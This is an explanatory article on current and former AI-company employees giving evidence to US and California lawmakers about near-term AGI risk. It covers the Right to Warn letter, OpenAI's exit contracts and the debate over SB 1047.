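# AI company insiders as legislative witnesses on near-term AGI risk, 2024 to 2026

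## The charge that AI risk is science fiction, and what insiders could say to it

Since 2024, current and former staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI have been giving evidence to American lawmakers about its dangers. They have repeatedly testified that people inside these companies expect to build AI as capable as a human within years, and that the companies are not ready to make it safe. These witnesses joined an existing debate about AI risk. The most familiar objection in that debate, the science-fiction charge, is that catastrophic AI risk belongs to films and novels, so legislators should not act on it.

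People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, described it to the Senate as AI that is "roughly as smart as a human" (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted the company's own definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had used a stricter definition at a hearing in July 2023, describing machines that match or exceed human abilities "in every relevant dimension" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

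Toner thought the dispute over wording was a distraction. She argued that what matters for policy is that billions of dollars and thousands of very able people are going into machines that can do a growing share of human tasks. That is fair, but the wording matters once a witness gives a date. A system could do most paid work better than people and still fall short of Russell's standard, so two witnesses who expect much the same machines could give dates for AGI that are years apart.

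A frontier AI company builds the most capable general models of its day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. An insider is a current or former employee or board member of an AI company who speaks from experience there. Chief executives have that experience too, but they testify on the company's behalf, whereas Toner told senators her views were her own. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger. The law often protects only some of these disclosures, and Toner asked Congress to give AI employees clear legal channels to raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.

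### How a hearing takes evidence

Much of the testimony came in congressional hearings, which differ from trials in ways that affect how much the testimony can prove. A committee usually invites its witnesses and can subpoena one who refuses. Each witness submits a written statement, which members can read beforehand, and delivers a shorter one aloud. Witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Committee first stand and take an oath. At the committee's AI hearing on 12 September 2023, the oath used the courtroom wording, including the promise to tell the whole truth (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*).

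Senators then take turns asking questions and can send more in writing afterwards. At the AI hearings of 2023, they asked questions in rounds of five or seven minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered written questions from four senators after he appeared on 16 May 2023. The hearing's printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists the questions and his responses.

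A witness under oath risks prosecution for knowingly lying, but not for being sincerely wrong about the future. The courtroom rules that exclude most hearsay don't apply at a Senate hearing, so a former employee may tell senators what colleagues believed without any of them appearing to confirm it. No opposing lawyer cross-examines the witness, and a senator with seven minutes has little time to test an answer.

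### Four claims in one phrase

Bill Dally was chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train its models. On 12 September 2023, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality" (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally*). He argued that AI is a software program limited by its training, its inputs and the nature of its output. A model that answers questions might explain how to fly an aircraft, but it could not commandeer one, because nobody had connected it to the controls. He concluded that people would always decide how much power to give AI.

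Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". According to Miller's transcript, Dally then narrowed his claim to AI that gets out of control. He said he had not called autonomous AI science fiction, since self-driving vehicles already existed. The safeguard, he said, was to keep a human between the model's output and anything that could do grievous harm.

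This is a serious argument, but it depends on somebody keeping the human there. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's methods, had already given the same subcommittee a counterexample in May. Weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside tools, other developers built Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model direct access to the internet and the ability to write source code. People were making these connections because they found them useful. Dally also conceded in his statement that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, which fits poorly with his assurance that an AI "can do only what we train it to do".

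Other sceptics made a similar complaint without using the phrase "science fiction". In December 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, told a bipartisan Senate meeting on AI risk that AI had many beneficial uses and that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (Ng, 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). The following year, opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, used the science-fiction charge to argue against the bill.

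People who call AI risk science fiction can mean at least four things: that the danger is far off, that no serious person believes in it, that there is no evidence for it, or that it is a marketing ploy. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different answers.

Someone can think the danger is far off and still want laws, as Marcus did. He told the senators in May 2023 that AGI was not close, despite the media hype, and loosely guessed it was 50 years away. He also called for a safety review before any company released a model to 100 million people.

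The claim that no serious person believes in the danger shows up in a single word of Dally's written statement, where he attributes the fear to "some pundits". Seven weeks earlier a chief executive and two eminent professors had put versions of that fear to the same subcommittee. (When he read his statement aloud, the pundits had gone and it was just "some".)

Most of Dally's case is a strong form of the claim that there is no evidence. Dally argues that nothing in the way people build and connect these models could produce the disaster.

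The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued that companies like OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and made the term, in the writer Brian Merchant's words, "central to their marketing efforts". In September 2024, Toner said that policy circles usually treated AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy".

### The rebuttal came before the insiders

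Senator Blumenthal did not need former employees to persuade him that the charge was weak, and had been rejecting it since his first AI hearing, on 16 May 2023. He opened that hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, and called the advances behind such tools "no longer fantasies of science fiction". He was thinking mostly of present harms, such as disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and housing discrimination, and his biggest fear was the loss of jobs.

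By 25 July he had gone further. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was scary, and that they focused on the science-fiction image of a machine out of control and copying itself. He thought the written statements he had read from that day's witnesses were objective and grounded in fact, and that they reinforced those nightmares. "The future is not science fiction or fantasy," he said, adding that it was already here.

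The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists three witnesses that day: Russell; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had helped invent modern deep learning. Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He singled out five years as worrying because it would leave too little time to prepare.

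Amodei described a six-month study in which Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He reported that existing tools could supply some of the specialist steps that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. Blumenthal had already put this more starkly in his opening remarks, describing the most severe biological dangers as two years away, perhaps less, rather than as a substantial risk.

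Russell drew partly on history, recalling that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control once they outstripped human powers, and that the field had ignored him. His written statement also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal read the line out with relish. Rutherford's mistake is a good warning against trusting an expert who says that something cannot happen, but it is not evidence that AGI will happen.

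Blumenthal again rejected the science-fiction label when the insiders testified in September 2024, but he had held that view for more than a year, so his agreement with them isn't evidence that they changed his mind.

### Why executives' warnings sounded like marketing

Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 was the most prominent warning that year from inside the industry. He told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

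A listener could reasonably suspect a sales pitch, because saying that a product could endanger the world implies that it is powerful, and a company that needs enormous sums for computing has reason to want investors to believe that. Licensing raised another suspicion. At the same hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that only large companies can afford to follow keep small ones out. Altman, whether from candour or good preparation, had just said much the same, urging that regulatory pressure fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead rather than on start-ups or open-source projects.

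On the question of motive, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI. That addressed his own finances at the time, but not the interests of the company, which had begun as a non-profit and which Marcus described as now largely beholden to Microsoft. Marcus nonetheless vouched for Altman. Sitting beside him, Marcus said, he found the sincerity of Altman's fears physically apparent in a way that television did not convey. Critics rarely say this on the record, but a reader of the transcript cannot check Marcus's impression.

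Altman was also vague about the most serious risks. Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs, and did not say that the industry might cause significant harm to the world, in many different ways, until Marcus pointed out that he had never named his worst fear.

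Amodei's testimony in July was more specific, but the senators still asked about money. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, first asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei said press reports of a $300 million investment for a stake of at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct.

The companies' conduct outside the hearings added to the suspicion. Fortune (2023) reported before the May hearing that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they considered heavy-handed. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports that David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, told senators in September 2024 that chief executives called publicly for regulation while technology lobbyists tried to block or weaken it.

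### What an insider could add

Insiders who have left a company, or who criticise their current employer, are harder to accuse of promoting the company's products. They may have other motives, such as a grievance, and may still hold shares in the company. But the value of their testimony depends mostly on the kind of statement they make, and three kinds recur.

A report of belief is testimony about what people inside a company expect or fear. It directly answers the claim that no serious person believes in the danger, because a witness who worked among the engineers can say that they do. It also weakens the claim that talk of AGI is marketing. If staff say to one another in private what the chief executive says on stage, the talk is not only advertising.

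But a report that engineers expect AGI does not show that AGI is near. Experts can be too hopeful about their field as easily as they can be too dismissive, as Rutherford was. People who think AGI is a fantasy are also unlikely to apply for jobs at a company that exists to build it, so belief in AGI is widespread among its staff partly because of who applies.

A report of practice is testimony about what a company did or failed to do. Its advantage is that records can confirm or refute it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, which emails, test logs and dates could in principle confirm. An insider can also report that a test did not happen or that nobody acted on a warning. Such testimony bears only indirectly on the claim that there is no evidence, because proof that a company skimped on safety work shows that nobody should rely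 on its assurances, but not how dangerous the technology is. Amodei's biology study was more relevant because it concerned what the models themselves could do, but the senators had only his summary of it.

The remaining option is a forecast, the witness's own estimate of what will happen and when. Only a forecast directly addresses the claim that the danger is far off, but it is also the easiest to dismiss, because another expert can always give a different number. Within ten weeks in 2023, one subcommittee heard Marcus suggest 50 years for AGI and Bengio suggest that human-level AI might take five. Toner told the senators that there was no high-quality, neutral method for deciding between such views. Working inside a company may improve a forecast, since the witness may have seen systems that the public has not, but the senators cannot see those systems and must take the witness's judgement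 on trust.

Toner said in her statement that scientists and engineers at the leading companies regarded AGI as "an entirely serious goal". She said that she herself did not know how long there was to prepare for AI smarter than people, or how hard it would be to control.

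## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had reason to fear that criticising it would cost them a lot of money. Employees often received most of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Start-up workers tend to think of vested equity as money they have already earned, but under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could keep it only if they signed another contract.

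That contract included a non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed its terms on 17 May 2024. She wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

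The secrecy mattered as much as the ban on criticism. A legislator who noticed that OpenAI's former staff never criticized the company could not have known that their equity depended on their silence. Asked why he had resigned on 15 February 2024, William Saunders answered "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of departures from the company. Seven months later, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Saunders told the Senate under oath that OpenAI gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, that those who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anybody they had.

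On 22 May, Piper published a second story on how OpenAI got departing employees to sign its exit papers. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity".

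OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and must wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. If a former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that made anyone who did not sign ineligible for future tender offers. Equity they could never sell would be worth little, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken any back.

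In a public apology on 18 May, Sam Altman had written that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though he should have. Piper then found that the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity contained the clawback clauses and had Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023. He may have signed without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month before the story broke.

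### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it kept

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

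OpenAI was inconsistent in how it released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their experiences in his newsletter *OpenAI #8*. Some emails released the recipient outright, while others stated only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that he could now criticise the company but apparently still could not mention that he had promised not to. He asked the human resources department for permission to talk about it and received it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the same period, put the number of former employees who had been unable to criticise the company in the hundreds and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release.

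OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements. Beth Barnes, a former employee who had moved to the AI evaluation group METR, thought they discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because they covered anything a person had observed inside the company. She also said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her own decisions, so the threat of losing equity did not deter everyone equally.

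Roughly, a non-disparagement agreement stops a former employee from giving an opinion of the company, and a confidentiality agreement stops them from giving the facts behind it. After 23 May, most of OpenAI's former staff could tell a senator that they distrusted the company, but they still took a legal risk if they gave detailed reasons that an investigator could check. The Right to Warn letter appeared 12 days later.

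### The argument and the four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, begins by affirming the technology's benefits. It then lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to manipulation and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The letter notes that the companies, governments and other AI experts have already acknowledged these risks, and it offers no further argument for them.

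The signatories argue that the public cannot find out how large the risks are. AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the signatories do not trust all of them to share it voluntarily.

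As long as no government effectively oversees the companies, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let those employees raise concerns only with the company, which may be failing to act on them. Ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

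That last step is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Toner described the practical difficulty to the Senate that September. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said a worried employee has to guess whether a concern is enough of a financial matter to be protected by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets.

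In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's non-disclosure and related agreements broke federal rules, partly by requiring employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They had no comparable rule to cite against a company preparing badly for AGI. Legislators have since tried to close that gap.

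The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Under the second, it would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third would also let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

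Under the fourth principle, the contentious one, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories said that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. This would give a company that wanted to keep its secrets a good reason to build the process. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Saunders and fellow signatory Daniel Ziegler both explained the purpose this way.

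Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and cared about AGI risk himself, called the letter a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he thought that leaking a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous, and that the fourth principle would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it on their own judgement. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers might later expose what they had heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch.

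"Carte blanche" was inaccurate because the freedom to publish was conditional, but Achiam had found a real weakness in the letter, which does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If no company had an adequate process in June 2024, employees would have been free to publish immediately, with each deciding whether the condition was met. Mowshowitz also thought the fourth principle went too far, though he sympathised with the signatories and considered the first three principles uncontroversial.

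Jacob Hilton, a signatory, defended the letter with a more modest example. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, a set of promises about testing its models for dangerous abilities. If the team responsible had too little time to do the tests properly, its members could tell only the company that had set the deadline, and the public would have no good way to find out that OpenAI had broken its word.

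### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The named former OpenAI employees were Hilton, Saunders, Ziegler, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organise the group. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda, previously at Anthropic, still worked. Three outside scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had testified to the Senate the previous summer, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023.

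Nobody then working at OpenAI signed by name. Kokotajlo said that they feared retaliation. Achiam, by contrast, wrote that staff had always been free to voice worries about AGI in public, with leadership's support, as long as they kept confidential information private. Both accounts could be true if employees felt safe discussing the danger in general but not criticising their employer for its part in it.

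Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave the most detailed account of retaliation. He said that he had written a memo about weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a security incident, and that human resources had given him a warning for sharing it. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking information. He said someone told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz, who summarised the story, had seen no denial from OpenAI but cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side. The account is specific enough that OpenAI's personnel records could settle it.

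Anonymous signatures are weak evidence for a legislature because a committee cannot question the signatories or find out whether they built models or worked in an unrelated department. The four current employees who signed were also a small share of OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign in November 2023 unless the board reinstated Altman.

Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and no specific criticism of how either treated whistleblowers. He signed because he believed AGI could pose an existential threat and wanted to make clear that the demands were not aimed only at OpenAI.

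### Kokotajlo's forecasts and what he risked

The letter gives no date for AGI and never uses the term. Kokotajlo gave his own estimates in a New York Times story by Kevin Roose, published the same day and republished by the NZ Herald. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company had asked him to forecast AI progress. In his previous job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent.

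These forecasts are Kokotajlo's own, and the other signatories did not endorse them by signing the letter. Roose wrote that Kokotajlo had shortened his timelines after seeing how quickly AI was improving, but much of that improvement was visible to anyone who had used GPT-4, so it is hard to tell how much his forecasts relied on inside knowledge. The 50 per cent forecast is also nearly impossible to refute with a single outcome, because it gives even odds to AGI not arriving by the end of 2027. The 70 per cent figure is harder still to assess, because it covers everything from a severe catastrophe to extinction.

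Kokotajlo's sincerity is much easier to establish. When he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose vested equity worth roughly $1.7 million. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that this was 85 per cent or more of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He also said he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

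Kokotajlo did not lose his equity in the end. OpenAI's reversal in May protected vested equity for people who had not signed, and Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented the group without charge, later wrote that the company had restored Kokotajlo's. But Kokotajlo could not have known in April that this would happen. Someone who talks up AGI to make OpenAI's equity more valuable does not usually offer to give that equity up. The suspicion that Altman's warnings were marketing therefore does not fit Kokotajlo, though his willingness to lose the equity does not make his forecast any more accurate.

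### How much the letter could prove

The journalist Casey Newton criticized the letter in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published in his newsletter Platformer. He predicted that it would be "a Rorschach test". People who already feared AI would welcome the news that some employees took the danger seriously, while everyone else would see doomsayers again warning of disaster without compelling evidence. He complained that the signatories had not connected their fears to particular products or decisions and had said little about what safe development would look like.

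Newton was largely right about the letter's content. It discloses no incident, test result or internal document. His explanation, that the signatories' own agreements prevented them from saying more, is fair, but a senator who wanted proof that the technology was dangerous still had none. Roose reported another reason for doubt, which was that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with preventing existential threats from AI. Critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios.

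OpenAI did not dispute any of this in detail. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees. The hotline partly met the second principle, but the signatories had also asked for a way to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

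Newton found only one specific complaint in the press coverage, and it has held up well. Kokotajlo told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The two companies' joint deployment safety board was supposed to review new models first, but Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft never got its approval. He said that when the board received reports of Bing behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

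Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but Microsoft later admitted that they had. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* places the admission after a New Yorker investigation, but members of Congress were already citing the admission in August 2024.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft flatly contradicted it, so a committee weighing the two in June 2024 might reasonably have believed the company. But because Kokotajlo had made a factual claim, Microsoft had to give a factual answer, which turned out to be false. The episode established that a safety review had failed to control a launch, though it did not establish that GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe.

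The letter was an uneven response to the charge that the danger was science fiction. People who had worked on these systems named human extinction as a possible result, which made it harder to claim that no serious person believed in the danger. But the letter offered nothing new to anyone who thought the danger was distant or unsupported by evidence. Its best-supported claim was about contracts, because Piper had already published them.

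### From the letter to Congress

Congress took up the contracts first. Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had introduced its hotline in March and had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own letter on 1 August.

A week later, on 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent Altman a longer set of questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They wrote that current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter announcing they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". They dated the open letter to "last month", although it had appeared in June.

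The quoted words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned in April, not from the open letter. Warren and Trahan's footnote cites Roose's story, and the NZ Herald's copy of it shows that Roose took the words from that email. Kokotajlo also gave much the same reason publicly in April and repeated it in a statement on 4 June. Saunders likewise told the Senate in September that he had "lost faith" in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

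Warren and Trahan quoted the email as if it were the open letter, and so presented one man's reason for resigning as the whole group's judgement of OpenAI. The signatories had jointly written that they did not think all AI companies could be relied on to share information voluntarily, which is a much milder criticism and applies to the whole industry. Two of the 13 had signed as current or former staff of Google DeepMind, and Nanda had expressly said that he was not criticising his employers.

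They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined any of the employees concerned. They requested copies of its staff handbooks since January 2022 and asked whether the handbook or the employment agreement took precedence if they conflicted. They also asked for a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and who had the power to veto a release.

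Warren and Trahan also pressed Altman on his investments. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, but they cited reports that his other holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion and included companies that did business with OpenAI. When OpenAI announced a deal with Reddit, for example, Reddit's share price rose, adding $69 million to the value of his stake.

Nearly all of this could be settled with documents. The two lawmakers could ask whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures without deciding whether AGI was three years away or fifty. The open letter reached the Senate the following month, when Saunders appended its text to his written testimony.

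## The insider letters supporting California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, while members of Congress were sending Altman questions, California's legislature was preparing to vote on SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced in February. The Right to Warn letter had asked companies for voluntary promises, but SB 1047 was a specific piece of legislation, and some insiders supported it while others opposed it.

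The bill covered developers that spent more than $100 million training a model. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, test whether the model could cause critical harm and be able to shut it down. Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024) gives the final standard as "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage. The bill would have let the state attorney general act if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). It would also have protected whistleblowers.

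### Who said "science fiction"

Most of the evidence that opponents called the danger science fiction comes from people who disagreed with them, and none of the three accounts below names anyone who used the phrase. Wiener told Piper (2024) in July that some opponents had said "this is all science fiction" and that anyone focused on safety belonged to a cult. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that "some AI investors" had said the bill rested on "science fiction scenarios". Later that month, KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent industry figures, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were "dismissing those worries as science fiction".

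Opponents who objected by name used milder words. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Andrew Ng, who had called fears of catastrophe overblown at the Senate's forum in 2023, told KQED in August that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". In September, Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "theoretical harms".

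The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" in a letter dated 22 August 2024 (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*). Lofgren similarly wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy".

"Hypothetical" and "premature" are weaker words than "science fiction". A person who calls a risk hypothetical may mean only that nobody has seen the harm yet. Someone who calls a rule premature concedes more, because that implies the problem might arise later. In its letter, the Chamber accepted that government had an important role in mitigating AI's potential risks.

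Some opponents were blunter in the comments on *Open Letter*, a September petition asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Rohan Tandon, a manager at Panther Labs, wrote that AI was "overblown marketing" and that true artificial intelligence was unlikely in the next 100 years. Travis Porco asked the governor to ignore "doomsayers who have no evidence". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, criticised the bill's supporters instead. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of organisations with ties to effective altruism that backed the bill.

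### The opponents' best reasons

The opponents' best arguments could apply even if the danger was real. Ng wanted the law to govern uses of AI rather than the models themselves, since a general model has countless uses, many of them harmless. Wiener responded in an August interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He wanted both to punish people who misuse a model and to ask developers to reduce the risk where they reasonably can. He added that some of the people telling him to regulate applications were also opposing bills that did so.

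Another worry concerned open models such as Meta's Llama, which start-ups and universities can download and build on. CalChamber (2024) quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as saying that a kill switch would further discourage students and researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. Wiener had amended the bill so that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that had left their possession. The amendment dealt with the kill switch but not with Ng's fear that companies facing a possible lawsuit from the attorney general would stop sharing their models.

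Neil Chilson, who worked on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, raised perhaps the hardest problem in a comment on the veto petition. He argued that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be to do what other companies did. Safety methods would then freeze at their current state when they needed to improve. Insider testimony that the danger was real would not have answered his objection that the bill would make safety worse.

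### How Wiener answered

Wiener told Piper that his opponents contradicted themselves by calling the danger fictional while saying they could not possibly accept liability if it came true. Bengio and colleagues made the same point, arguing that if the risks were really fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them.

This argument is appealing but incomplete. A company that estimates the risk at zero would still have to pay for testing and lawyers, and might doubt that an attorney general would agree with its estimate. Much of Ng's complaint was about those costs.

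Wiener had a better answer, which was to cite the companies' own promises. He told Piper that they "have to do the safety testing they all say they are currently doing" or said they intended to do. A company cannot easily dismiss a risk as fiction while promising the White House that it will test for it. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told KQED that people could support it without believing in an "AI-terminator". They only had to believe that AI might help hackers or a foreign state take down critical infrastructure, or help someone build a biological weapon.

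Wiener drew on insiders but seldom identified them. In February 2024 he told Semafor of some concern about inadequate safety protocols at one large corporation, which he declined to name. He told Piper that the bill began in early 2023 with salons and dinners attended by "front-line AI technologists" and start-up founders. In October 2025 he said more explicitly that some of these people worked at AI labs and were worried about relying on non-binding pledges (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025).

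By Wiener's account, insiders influenced SB 1047 more than a year before the Right to Warn letter. They were private advisers, and neither the public nor other legislators could question them or check what they had said.

### The former employees' letter of 22 August

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had answered the senators' questions about exit contracts three weeks earlier, signed the letter. He supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted federal rules. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

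Kwon never called the risks fictional, and his argument that they were a job for the National Security Council implied that they were fairly serious. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a slight exaggeration, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, though he did not dispute what the safety protocols should contain.

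William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, answered their former employer the next day in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that OpenAI and other companies were racing to build AGI, which they defined in OpenAI's words as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". As evidence that legislators could check for themselves, they cited the company's mission statement and the billions of dollars it was raising. They warned that, along the way, the companies might create systems that could enable unprecedented cyberattacks or help someone make biological weapons. They did not say when AGI might arrive, although Kokotajlo had given even odds of AGI by 2027 two months earlier.

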